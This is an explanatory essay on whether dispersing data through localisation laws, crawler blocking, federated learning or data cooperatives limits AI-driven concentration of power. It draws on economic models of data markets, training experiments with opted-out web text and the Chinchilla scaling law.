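# Does decentralising data limit the concentration of power through AI?

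## What dispersing data is supposed to prevent

Data decentralisation is any arrangement that stops one party from holding or using a whole body of data. Examples include a law that makes companies store records inside the country, a newspaper's decision to block AI companies from copying its archive, and an agreement among hospitals to train a shared model while each keeps its own patient files. People want such arrangements for many reasons, including privacy and national security, but some also hope to prevent AI from concentrating power. AI systems learn from data, so whoever gathers the most should end up with the best AI and an advantage over everybody else. If the data stays scattered across countries, institutions and individuals, no company or government should be able to get that far ahead.

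This reasoning assumes a good deal about how AI uses data, and the assumptions are easier to examine with the basic process in view.

### How developers use data

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, start with pretraining. They feed a model an enormous collection of text, images or audio, much of it from the internet, and software adjusts the strength of the model's internal connections when the model makes mistakes. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Developers count the text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word.

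Pretraining gives the model broad knowledge. The developer then adapts it to particular tasks in post-training, using more specialised data such as a large set of X-ray images, people's judgements of which answers are better, or mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Producing much of this data once took a lot of human labour, but developers now increasingly use synthetic data, which a model or a simulation produces. After release, the developer also studies what users ask, where the system fails and what users think of it, then updates the system accordingly. Outsiders seldom see this usage data.

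All of this takes compute, meaning the calculations needed to train and run a model, or the chips that perform them. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 arithmetic operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. For years, most progress came from using larger models, more data and more compute in pretraining. Since January 2025, more of it has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. An archive that mattered a lot for pretraining may therefore matter little for the next improvement, and the reverse is also possible.

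### Harari's argument

The historian Yuval Noah Harari makes the strongest case for dispersal in his *Atlantic* essay *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018). He writes that land was once the most important asset, and politics was a struggle to control it. In the modern era, machines and factories became more important than land. He predicts that in the twenty-first century data will overtake both, and politics will become a struggle over where data flows.

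Harari then compares how political systems handle information. A democracy spreads information processing and decision-making over many people and institutions, while a dictatorship concentrates them in one place. With twentieth-century technology, concentration was a handicap because nobody at the centre could take in everything fast enough to decide well. Harari counts this among the reasons the Soviet economy fell behind the American one. Machine learning could make concentration an advantage, because algorithms improve as they get more data to analyse. He argues that a database with everything about a billion people will yield much better algorithms than one with partial information on a million. A government that ordered all its citizens to have their DNA sequenced and to share their medical data would gain an immense advantage in medical research over societies that keep such records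 private.

His remedy is to prevent "too much data from being concentrated in too few hands" and to "keep distributed data processing more efficient than centralized data processing". A parliament can legislate for the first but not the second, which depends on how the technology works. The first is hard to sustain without the second, because if pooled data gives much better medicine or much better weapons, a society that keeps its data apart falls behind a rival that pools it.

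Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning isn't feasible because the knowledge it needs is scattered through the economy. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that powerful AI weakens this obstacle by turning unwritten local know-how into something others can use, and by letting whoever receives that knowledge process far more of it. They predict larger firms and more concentrated industries, and warn that centralising economic power can centralise political power too, though they discuss conditions that still favour decentralisation.

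Harari is less certain than his essay's title suggests. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, a later interview about his book *Nexus*, he calls the advantage of centralised systems a "prominent hypothesis", but says a central AI will sooner or later make terrible mistakes that a dictatorship has no mechanism for correcting. He also doesn't favour the 1918-style solution of seizing the asset.

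Governments could nationalise data, as the Soviet government nationalised Russia's large industries. Harari writes that this would curb the big corporations, but that history gives little reason to feel safer with overly powerful governments in control. He also admits that data is far harder to regulate than land or machines, because it moves at the speed of light and anyone can copy it.

### Sharing data and controlling access to it

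Viktor Mayer-Schoenberger, a professor of internet governance at Oxford, has a similar fear but proposes nearly the opposite remedy. In *Why Data Should Be Shared* (2025), he describes a feedback effect in which more data makes a better product, which brings more customers, who bring more data. Google trained its spellchecker some twenty years ago on the typing errors of billions of users, and no competitor had anything like that supply. He would compel companies to give others access to the data they hold, especially data that isn't about people.

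He has little faith in the alternatives. He argues that laws giving individuals control over their personal data fail because few of the many people who care about it exercise that control. Ownership rights would force users of data to negotiate licences, which is hardest for individuals and start-ups. After a platform is broken up, whoever has the most data still has the advantage. Compulsory access, by contrast, has a track record. In the 1950s an antitrust settlement made the telephone company AT&T let American firms use its transistor patents for free, and start-ups went on to design integrated circuits.

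The remedy relies on data being non-rival, which means that many parties can use it at once without using it up. Google could share its search records and still have them, whereas a landowner who gives away a field loses it. Mayer-Schoenberger could therefore accept many companies each holding the same large amount of data, while Harari wants nobody to hold too much. If every company had to share its data, the strongest developer could also collect from everyone else. The EU rules that Mayer-Schoenberger cites only require large platforms to share with smaller competitors.

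Courtney Radsch, who works on journalism at the Open Markets Institute, argues in *Layered Data, Layered Power* (2026) that the size of a company's data holdings explains only part of its power. Radsch sorts the data behind generative AI into four categories: what a company and its users generate, what it licenses from others, what it takes from the open web, and what AI models produce. A company can draw power from these by already owning a large stock, by deciding who else may use the data and on what terms, and by collecting fresh data from people who use its products.

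Radsch's most telling examples concern the terms of access to data. Google trains its models on YouTube videos while telling other companies that doing so breaks YouTube's terms of service. After the discussion site Reddit struck a deal with Google, it blocked other search engines' crawlers (programs that copy web pages), leaving Google's as the only search engine with access. Website owners who want to keep their pages out of Google's AI risk becoming less visible in its search results, because Google doesn't meaningfully separate crawling for AI from crawling for search. Google doesn't need to own the websites to do any of this. Radsch concedes that exclusive deals are extraordinarily rare, and that licensed data is unlikely to be decisive as long as it isn't exclusive.

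### Four arrangements with one name

A hospital that wants to "decentralise" its patient records might mean storing them on a server in its own country, as data localisation laws require. But the server might still belong to a foreign cloud company. *AI's Political Impact*, a chapter of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, warns that the law of such a company's home country can apply to data stored abroad, for instance in a serious criminal investigation.

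The hospital might care more about custody, and keep the records itself instead of passing them to a ministry or a cloud company. But custody doesn't restrict what the hospital does with the records, and a hospital short of money may sell copies.

A right to refuse access is also distinct from custody, since people who don't hold the data can have it. Patients, for example, may have a legal right to withhold consent. Radsch reports that Cloudflare, an infrastructure company that routes about 20 percent of global traffic, recently began blocking AI crawlers by default. This gave website owners some power to refuse access without moving their files, but through a setting that one company controls.

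Finally, the hospital could join in federated learning. It would train a copy of a shared model on its own machines and send only the resulting changes to an aggregator, the party that combines the changes from all participants and usually controls the finished model. The records never leave the building, yet much of what a developer wanted from them does. (Engineers also speak of "decentralised training" when they spread computing over several data centres. A single company can do that with data it alone holds.)

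### Whose power, and over whom

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, an essay on AI governance, defines extreme concentration as someone gaining an asymmetric advantage from AI and then using it in a way that disempowers the majority. One of its examples is a government that adds AI to its security apparatus and represses its citizens. Another is a developer that makes its systems widely available but captures almost all of the economic benefit.

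A developer's lead over its rivals, a state's lead over other states, and a government's power over its own population are different dangers, and a measure that reduces one can increase another. A law that moves citizens' records from foreign servers to domestic ones may reduce a foreign government's access to them, but it can also make them easier for the domestic police to obtain. Compulsory data sharing could narrow a developer's lead at home but also help a rival state's companies.

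Dispersal can even hurt the weaker side in dealings between countries. According to *AI's Political Impact*, developing countries might use their data as leverage against the major AI powers, which want it to build models and enter markets. But a government can't bargain with data it has no way to bring together, and much of this data is scattered across informal systems, government agencies and dozens or hundreds of language communities, many too small to justify a specialised model.

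### What has to be true

For dispersed data to limit any of these kinds of power, four conditions must hold at once:

1. The party that seeks power needs the data.
2. Nothing else can replace it.
3. The data stays dispersed in practice, whatever the law or the contract says.
4. The holders can refuse together.

Whether someone needs a particular dataset depends on their purpose. A developer that wants a model to write better software can probably do without a country's tax files, but a government that wants to know who attended a protest needs records of those particular people and can't substitute other data.

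Possible replacements include similar data from elsewhere, synthetic data, extra compute, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Harari's own essay includes an awkward example, AlphaZero, a Google program that learned chess in four hours by playing against itself, without any record of human games. It then played 100 games against Stockfish 8, a program that drew on centuries of human chess experience, and won 28 and drew the rest. Restricting access to records of human games could not have stopped AlphaZero. But a program can tell from the rules of chess whether it has won, and few other activities have such a clear test of success. Radsch doubts that synthetic data can be enough on its own for generative AI, because good synthetic data comes from good models, and those models learned from large quantities of real data.

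Whether data stays dispersed depends partly on the enforcement of data protection laws. As of 2026, 73 percent of developing countries had such laws, but *AI's Political Impact* describes enforcement as rare. Governments also increasingly ask technology companies for the personal information they hold, so one ministry may be able to gather records dispersed across many firms by requesting them from each firm.

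Joint refusal matters because a single refusal usually changes very little. One user's data adds almost nothing to a prediction of that user's behaviour if the company already has data on similar people, as economists have also shown in formal models. Even if many users withheld their data, the firms with the largest existing datasets would keep their advantage. One response is the data cooperative, in which people pool their data and bargain as a group. India and Kenya have small pilots with gig workers and others in the informal economy. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) proposes that researchers, journalists and creative professionals form industry-wide joint ventures to negotiate the right to train AI on their work. They would start from a weak position, because publishers already sign confidential contracts with AI companies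 and so cannot compare terms.

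## Economic theory: when scattered data limits a large firm

Economists have worked mostly on three of the four conditions: how much a firm needs the data, what it could use instead, and whether the people who hold the data can refuse to provide it. Their models mainly concern a firm's lead over its rivals, and most describe search engines, retailers or carmakers, so applying them to frontier AI developers takes some guesswork.

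### Data and compute as substitutes

A developer turns data and compute into a model. Economists describe this kind of process with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. One standard form is

Q = (½D^r + ½C^r)^(1/r)

where Q is output (here, how good the model is), D is data, C is compute, and r is a number below 1 that sets how easily one input replaces the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − r). If it is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a developer short of data can make up much of the shortfall with compute. If it is below 1, they are complements, like flour and ovens in a bakery. A bigger oven doesn't help a baker who has run out of flour.

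Suppose two developers each have 100 units of data. The large one has 400 units of compute and the small one has 25. A new law, or a wave of refusals to share data, then halves the data of both.

| | Output before | Output after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (elasticity 2): large developer | 225 | 183 | 19% |
| Substitutes (elasticity 2): small developer | 56 | 36 | 35% |
| Complements (elasticity ½): large developer | 160 | 89 | 44% |
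| Complements (elasticity ½): small developer | 40 | 33 | 17% |

The large developer starts with four times the small one's output in each case. If compute substitutes well for data, halving everyone's data raises that ratio to five, because the large developer was getting most of its output from compute. If compute substitutes badly, the ratio falls to 2.7, because the large developer has far more compute than it can use effectively with its remaining data. With an elasticity of exactly 1, both developers lose 29 percent of their output and the ratio stays at four.

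The developers might respond by buying more compute. In the first case, the large developer needs 31 percent more to regain its old output, while the small one needs 150 percent more. In the second case, no amount of compute is enough for the large developer, because 50 units of data cannot support more than 100 units of output.

These numbers are invented, and real restrictions seldom take the same share of data from everyone. If a publisher licenses its archive to the highest bidder and blocks everyone else, only the other firms lose data, which widens the winner's lead whatever the elasticity is. Economists also have no agreed production function to replace this one. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) describes data as the "least formalized" input to AI and calls for production functions that capture that data is non-rival and that a dataset's value depends on what it is combined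 with. The elasticity could easily be high for general web text and low for the records of a rare disease.

### What more data is worth to a firm that already has a lot

In *A Model of the Data Economy*, Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026) study firms that use data to make predictions. Each firm chooses how to make its product, and the best method keeps shifting with tastes, costs and supply routes. Every sale gives the firm noisy data about which method is now best. A firm with more data chooses better, which starts the feedback effect that Mayer-Schoenberger describes.

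For a firm with little data, this loop can be strong enough that each gain in knowledge speeds up the next. It can also trap the firm, because a new company with a poor product sells little and therefore learns little. It may have to sell at a loss for a while to collect data, which Farboodi and Veldkamp compare to Amazon's early losses of $2.8 billion. They expect many firms to remain small and short of data, some to become very large, and few to stay in between for long.

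Once a firm has plenty of data, the returns diminish, because a forecast can't be better than perfect and no amount of data predicts a truly random event. Farboodi and Veldkamp fit their model to the American economy and estimate that GDP in 2018 would have been 22 percent lower if firms had had no data, but only 12 percent higher with an infinite amount. In 2003, when firms had less data, an infinite amount would have added almost 30 percent.

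A large stock of knowledge also goes out of date faster. Each period, a firm loses a share of its stock equal to 1 − 1/(ρ² + σ²Ω), where Ω is the precision of the firm's forecasts, ρ measures how persistent conditions are, and σ² measures how much they shift at random. With Farboodi and Veldkamp's values (ρ = 0.98 and σ² = 0.0026), a firm with a precision of 100 loses about 18 percent, and a firm with a precision of 400 loses half. The formula suits records of what customers want this month, but an archive of well-written prose probably goes out of date much more slowly.

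If this is right, taking the same share of data from every firm could badly hurt a small firm on the steep part of the curve and barely affect a large one on the flat part. Giving the small firm more data would then do more to close the gap than taking data from the large one.

Farboodi and Veldkamp assume a vast number of firms that all take prices as given, so no firm in their model can control a market. They find that for some parameter values, diminishing returns outweigh the loop from the start and no trap appears. The ceiling disappears if firms use data for research, because each period's discoveries add to the previous ones and more data can keep producing growth. A frontier developer may be closer to this version, since it uses what it learns from one AI model to build the next.

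### When learning from customers protects an incumbent

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model competition between an incumbent and an entrant. In each period both firms set prices, and the one with the more attractive offer wins all the customers. Each product has a basic value, plus an extra value that grows with the number of customers the firm has served, up to a maximum. Since winning customers now improves the product later, a firm may price below cost to get them.

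Hagiu and Wright predict the winner by calculating, for each firm, a discounted average of the value that learning would add to its product if it served the whole market from now on. The entrant wins if its basic product is better than the incumbent's by at least the incumbent's average minus the entrant's.

For example, suppose the basic products are equally good and both firms value next period's money at 90 percent of today's. The incumbent has learned all it can, and its data adds 10 to the value of its product. The entrant's data adds nothing yet, but will add 12 after one period of serving customers. The discounted average of what the entrant's data adds is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which is more than 10, so the entrant can undercut the incumbent and take the market. If the entrant needed two periods to learn, its average would be 0.81 × 12 = 9.72, and the incumbent would survive.

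So a data lead doesn't protect an incumbent from a rival that learns fast enough or has more to gain from learning. But the rival has to cover its losses while it learns, and Hagiu and Wright set no limit on how long it can do so. A developer that must also pay to train a leading system could run out of money before it gets the data it needs.

A product can learn from all its customers together, as when Google Maps uses drivers' speeds to predict traffic, or from one customer's history, as when a thermostat learns its owner's habits. A product that learns in both ways can create a coordination problem. Each customer wants to use whatever the others will use, so if they all expect that to be the incumbent's product, the incumbent can keep the market against a better rival. Hagiu and Wright think Google probably has this advantage in search, even though anyone can switch to Bing for free. In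 a separate policy article, *Data-enabled learning*, they add that such effects usually cause less lock-in than ordinary network effects.

In this model, Mayer-Schoenberger's remedy of making large companies share their data never reduces total welfare, but it can leave consumers worse off. An entrant that expects to receive the incumbent's data soon has less reason to attract customers with low prices now, so the incumbent can charge more. The risk to consumers is greatest when the entrant's product is good enough to put real pressure on the incumbent but not good enough to win without the data.

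Economic models of AI developers themselves are still rare. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a company that builds an application on top of a developer's model. As people use the application, the company learns to adapt that particular model more cheaply, which gives it a reason to stay when a rival developer appears. If the company merges with the incumbent developer, the application is committed to the incumbent's model even when a rival's would be cheaper to adapt. Restricting the developer's training data would do little about this advantage, because much of the useful knowledge belongs to the company that builds the application.

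Companies also use data to target advertising and offer personal discounts. De Cornière and Taylor (2019), in *Data and Competition*, warn that the variety of uses and models makes it hard to say in general how data affects competition.

### Who owns the data

*Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) starts from the fact that data is non-rival. Each firm in its model uses labour and data to make one product, and every unit sold generates one unit of new data. In the paper's main example, doubling a firm's data while keeping the same workers raises its output by about 4 percent. A firm can also learn from other firms' data, as a carmaker could train its self-driving software on data from trips in its rivals' cars. But when data is shared, people lose some privacy, and a firm whose competitors know more about its business is more likely to lose that business to one of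 them.

Jones and Tonetti compare an ideal planner with three sets of rules:

| | Share of a firm's data that others use | Consumption per person | Workers per firm | Yearly rate at which rivals displace firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal planner | 56% | 45.3 | 798 | 6.4% |
| Consumers own data | 49% | 44.7 | 848 | 4.8% |
| Firms own data | 13% | 40.7 | 953 | 0.3% |
| Government bans data sales | 0% | 22.4 | 987 | 0% |

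Firms that own data hoard it because they fear being displaced. A ban on data sales disperses data most thoroughly, since each firm can learn only from its own customers. It halves consumption compared with consumer ownership, and produces the largest firms and the safest incumbents. Consumer ownership does much better on both counts, but only because consumers sell copies of their data widely. Jones and Tonetti, in *Consumers should own their data*, expect people to pay more for a Tesla under this arrangement and perhaps recover the difference by selling their driving data to several companies. Ownership is scattered, but more companies hold the data than before. Harari's remedy of keeping any one party from getting too much data would require something else.

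Jones and Tonetti offer these figures as an illustration, not as estimates for a real economy. They assume that every firm is tiny, and that no firm can build up a stock of data because data becomes worthless after one period. They also assume that consumers can't commit to selling their data to only one buyer. If a frontier developer could sign exclusive contracts with millions of people, consumer ownership of data might have much the same effect as ownership by the developer.

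### Why refusing alone achieves little

In Jones and Tonetti's model, the sellers of data set the price. In *Too Much Data*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) instead assume that the buyer, a platform, sets it through take-it-or-leave-it offers. They also take into account that data about one person reveals something about others.

In their two-person example, a platform tries to guess what each person is like, and its information about someone is the amount by which data reduces its average squared error. The two people's characteristics have a correlation of 0.9, and each person values a unit of lost privacy at 1. If only one of them sells their data, the platform has to pay that person 0.50. If both sell, each will accept 0.22, because the other's data already reveals most of what the platform would learn about them. The platform therefore pays 0.44 for both people's data, less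 than it would pay for one person's alone.

Refusing to sell doesn't protect a person much either. When both people sell, the platform gains 0.63 units of information about each. If only one sells, it still gains 0.41 units about the one who refused, so refusing withholds only about a third of the information.

The same logic applies to a government that watches its own people. Acemoglu and colleagues mention concealing dissident activity as one reason people value privacy. But a dissident who keeps her own records private gains little if her friends' records show where she was.

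Competition between platforms doesn't reliably fix the problem and can make it worse. Some users may join a different platform because other members' data reveals information about them, and both platforms may then offer a poorer service because each has fewer members.

These people are weak because their data overlaps. If the correlation were zero, each would get 0.50 whatever the other did. A laboratory with measurements that nobody else has taken is in that position, but a news site whose stories also appear on twenty other sites isn't.

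### What a cooperative would change

Suppose the platform offers each of the two people 0.30. If each expects the other to sell, both will sell, since 0.30 is more than 0.22. If each expects the other to refuse, both will refuse, since 0.30 is less than 0.50. Either outcome is stable, and Acemoglu and colleagues assume the platform gets the one it prefers.

A data cooperative that decided for both people could refuse instead. It would also count the whole loss of privacy, 0.63 each, and so demand nearly three times what they accept separately. In this example, that is the most the platform would pay, so the cooperative would take all the platform's profit on the deal.

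But an informal agreement to refuse is easy to break. The platform can offer one person slightly more than 0.50, which is worth taking even if the other refuses. Protecting the second person's data is then worth only 0.22 to them, so the platform gets both people's data for about 0.72 instead of 1.25. A cooperative therefore needs contracts that stop members from selling on their own, as would any joint venture that journalists and researchers might form to license their work.

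Even a disciplined cooperative can't charge a developer more than the developer would lose by doing without the data. If a cooperative controlled half the data in the earlier example and data and compute were complements, withholding that data would reduce the large developer's output by 44 percent. If they were substitutes, the developer could make up for the missing data with 31 percent more compute, so it would pay no more than the price of that compute, however much work the data had taken to produce.

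Cong and Mayer (2023), in *Antitrust, Regulation, and User Union in the Era of Digital Platforms*, include a union of users in a model of competing platforms. Acemoglu and colleagues propose a different kind of intermediary, a trusted mediator that collects everyone's data. Before passing on the data of people who want to sell, it mathematically removes whatever that data would reveal about people who don't. They prove that this never leaves society worse off than the ordinary data market, but acknowledge that it works only if the mediator is completely trustworthy. Because the mediator would hold everyone's data in one place, anyone who took control of it, whether a company or a government, would gain the access that dispersal is meant to prevent.

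### Predictions that evidence can test

The most important unknown is whether compute can replace data. If the two are complements, a model trained on much less data should remain worse however much compute the developer adds. If they are substitutes, the developer should be able to close most of the gap with extra compute, perhaps by making synthetic data. Training experiments can measure this directly, and the answer may differ between pretraining and post-training.

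Farboodi and Veldkamp's curve implies that a small search engine should improve a lot if it receives the leader's records, while the leader should get only slightly worse with fewer records. Hagiu and Wright's work suggests that the size of the improvement also depends on how well the small search engine can learn from the records it receives.

Privacy laws provide a way to test the theory on whole markets. A law that reduces everybody's data should increase concentration if small firms are on the steep part of the curve, or if large firms can use compute instead. But concentration could also rise because large firms can more easily afford to comply, so a study has to separate the effect of losing data from the effect of compliance costs.

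Researchers can test the account of bargaining against the prices paid for data. If Acemoglu and colleagues are right, individuals and publishers of widely copied material should get very little, and owners of unusual collections should get much more. Sellers who organise should also get better terms than similar sellers who negotiate alone. If Jones and Tonetti are right about hoarding, companies should be most reluctant to license data to the buyers most likely to displace them, even at a good price.

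## Training experiments: what a model loses when data is withheld

The simplest way to learn what a body of data is worth to a developer is to train two otherwise identical models, one with the data and one without it. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* for data from websites that disallow AI crawlers.

### Leaving out the sites that refuse

A website's robots.txt file lists which crawlers may copy its pages and which may not. Fan and colleagues started from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. Using each site's robots.txt file from January 2025, they removed every page that was off limits to the crawlers of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several others, even if the site had not blocked crawlers when the page was first copied. This removed 8 percent of the tokens. News, science and technology, and health sites lost the most.

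They then trained one model on 100 billion tokens from the full collection and another on 100 billion tokens from the collection filtered to respect the refusals. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters, the values adjusted during training. On ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on the full collection averaged 42.5 percent and the one trained on the filtered collection averaged 42.8 percent.

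That small lead for the filtered model is almost certainly noise. It comes entirely from a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, on which the filtered model scored 57.5 and the other 52.2. Guessing gives 50. Without that test, the filtered model trails slightly, at 41.1 to 41.4. On a common-sense test with five possible answers, both models scored about 20 percent, no better than guessing, so that test couldn't have revealed a loss.

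Both models were also trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment shows the effect of training on different pages but provides little evidence about the effect of having fewer pages to train on.

Fan and colleagues next tested what would happen if the whole press withheld its data. They removed 1,158 news publishers from the filtered collection, which cut roughly another 4 percent of tokens, and trained a third model, which averaged 42.6. It did no worse on questions about political claims or facts that change over time, where one would expect newspapers to help most.

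The likely reason is that other sites repeat what newspapers publish. Fan and colleagues searched for documents that share a run of 50 words with a *New York Times* article. Filtering reduced the share of such documents in the collection only from 0.354 to 0.267 percent. One personal blog, for example, had republished an article about Google's quantum computing laboratory, and the *Times* cannot turn crawlers away from that blog as it can from its own site.

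The filtered model did perform noticeably worse on facts that usually appear in tables and lists, and on false claims written to fool a model. The clearest loss was in medicine. Fan and colleagues took a filtered model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, using either permitted pages alone or permitted pages plus blocked medical sites such as WebMD and JAMA Network. Adding the medical sites raised its score on biomedical research questions from 61.4 to 63.0, and on a set of public health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. Restoring the blocked news or science sites did not consistently improve scores in those subjects.

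But the restored medical sites held about 10 billion tokens and the restored news sites only about 1 billion, so the medical pages may have helped partly because they contained more text. The medical pages made almost no difference to a model trained on only 100 billion tokens in total. Withholding them probably does reduce a model's medical performance, but the loss is small and its size is uncertain.

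The larger worry is that frontier models are hundreds of times bigger than these. Bigger models memorise more of their training data, so they may lose more when some of it is withheld. Fan and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from *New York Times* articles. Their model scored 28.9 percent when trained with the blocked sites and 27.5 percent without them, while guessing would score 25 percent. GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model, scored 89.8 percent without being shown the articles. The small model learned almost nothing from the articles, so this test can't show much about their value. Fan and colleagues also say that their models were too small to test scientific and mathematical reasoning properly.

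### How much of the web is closed

The 8 percent figure dates from January 2025. More websites have refused since, but how many depends heavily on which websites one counts. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) read the robots.txt files of the million most visited sites for *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a tracker run by a news industry standards body, covers a narrower group. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), who sell a service that measures how visible companies are in AI answers, sampled young software and finance companies for *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*. The most recent count comes from SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026), a vendor's blog that relays scans by Cloudflare.

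| Sites counted | Date | Whose crawler they refuse | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Million most visited | September 2025 | OpenAI's | 10.6% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| Thousand most visited | September 2025 | OpenAI's | 25.2% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| 3,668 news outlets | September 2025 | OpenAI's | 34.2% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| Sites in the news industry's tracker | 2026 | Common Crawl's | 41.3% | IPTC |
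| 569 start-ups | October 2026 | Any that collects training data | 3.2% | Mehri and colleagues |
| 4,468 robots.txt files | November 2026 | OpenAI's | 21.5% | SEOmator |

Many developers start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Start-ups mostly want AI systems to read their marketing, whereas publishers have content to sell.

Eight weeks earlier, only 12.8 percent of the files in Cloudflare's scan blocked OpenAI's crawler. Website platforms and hosting companies often write the file for their customers, so such a fast increase may not reflect thousands of separate decisions.

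For training, the share of text matters more than the share of sites. A 2024 audit by Longpre and colleagues, summarised in *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), found restrictive rules on 26.5 percent of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most tokens to three training collections, but on only 3.4 percent of a random sample of domains. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimate that more than 20 percent of the FineWeb-Edu text collected before 2024 comes from domains that had blocked Common Crawl by August 2025. The apparent rise from 8 percent may be overstated, because they sampled only from the million most visited sites, which block crawlers more often than less visited ones.

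The sites that refuse also tend to be more reliable. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4 percent of news outlets rated high for factual reporting blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with 3.7 percent of those rated low. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) finds a similar divide between reputable news sites and misinformation sites. By at least one measure, this hasn't so far lowered the overall quality of the text that remains. The share of a large web collection that an automated grader rates as educational rose from 8.3 percent before 2022 to 9.7 percent since.

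None of these figures measures how much a leading developer has lost. A robots.txt file is only a request, although Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite tests in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it. Cloudflare reports that the share of its customers' sites reached by OpenAI's crawler fell from 35 to 29 percent in a year as more customers blocked it. But a block only prevents future copying. Common Crawl checks the file when it copies a page and keeps the copies it made earlier, and a developer that built its own archive in 2022 still has it. A newcomer can download Common Crawl's old pages but not a rival's private archive.

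Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that some sites, including the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, let in OpenAI's crawlers but blocked its competitors' because of licensing deals.

### Models trained only on permitted text

Fan and colleagues assumed that owners who had not objected to the use of their text consented to it. A stricter developer could use only text whose owner has given permission, which excludes most of the web. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, including research papers, government documents, computer code, old books and transcripts of YouTube videos. They left out text written by AI models, because nobody has settled whether the output of a model trained on unlicensed text can carry an open licence.

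Kandpal and colleagues used this text to train two models called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The 1-trillion-token model beat models of the same size and training budget, such as Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the tests. It was especially good at academic questions and programming, but fell behind on tests of everyday situations, such as choosing the likeliest next step in a household task. They suggest this is because the collection has too few personal blogs, tutorials, and pages about hobbies and sports.

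The supply of text was a bigger problem. To reach 2 trillion tokens, Kandpal and colleagues had to train Comma on the same mixture about twice, and on some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat Comma on most tests. The researchers rightly say that this isn't a fair comparison of licensed and unlicensed text, but it does show what a developer gives up if there isn't enough openly licensed text for a modern training run.

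Later projects have done more to work around the shortage than to end it. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduces TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained only on the Common Pile. It outperforms other permissively trained models of its size but not the larger Comma models or models trained on riskier text. *MixtureVitae* (2025) reports a smaller gap after adding reasoning, mathematics and instruction text, some of it synthetic. Projects also disagree about what counts as permitted. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a Dutch model's training collection, which excludes text under share-alike licences such as Wikipedia's.

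Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre, applies Fan and colleagues' milder rule at a much larger scale. According to *Apertus* (2025), the developers removed text from sites that had opted out by January 2025, even where the text came from crawls as old as 2013. This removed about 8 percent of their English text and 4 percent of their text in other languages, leaving enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens.

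*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model released in October 2026 scores 76.5 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 score 90.5 and 89.5 with models less than half that size. Withheld text is unlikely to explain most of this gap. The Apertus team thinks it set the large model's learning rate too low, and it stopped the latest training run halfway to free its chips for the next project. The smaller Apertus model, trained under the same data rules, follows instructions better than the Qwen model of similar size.

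In the Apertus project, the amount of data lost depended heavily on the default for domains missing from the team's database of robots.txt files. For a collection of web pages with images, the team removed only the domains known to object, which discarded about 2 percent of the collection. Keeping only pages from domains in the database would have discarded about 96 percent.

### The scaling law

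To estimate the effect of losing 8 percent, or half, or 96 percent of the data, one needs a formula that connects a model's error to the amount of text it reads. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022, after training more than 400 models on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. This scaling law is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where

- L is the model's average error when it predicts the next token, so lower is better;
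- E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next;
- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens;
- A and a are fitted constants that set how much error comes from the model's limited size and how quickly it shrinks as the model grows;
- B and b do the same for limited data.

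Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, they give an error of 1.69 + 0.046 + 0.084 = 1.820, where 0.046 comes from limited size and 0.084 from limited data.

Suppose that data holders withhold half the text. The data term rises from 0.084 to 0.102. To bring the loss back to 1.820, the developer must reduce the size term from 0.046 to 0.028, which takes a model 4.3 times as large. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so the developer needs 4.3 × ½, or about 2.1, times as much compute. If holders withhold only 8 percent, a model 14 percent larger is enough, and training compute rises by about 5 percent.

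Even an infinitely large model can only reduce the size term to zero, which makes up for a data term of at most 0.130. The data term reaches that level when holders withhold 79 percent of the text. If they withhold more, no model is large enough to make up the loss, according to the formula.

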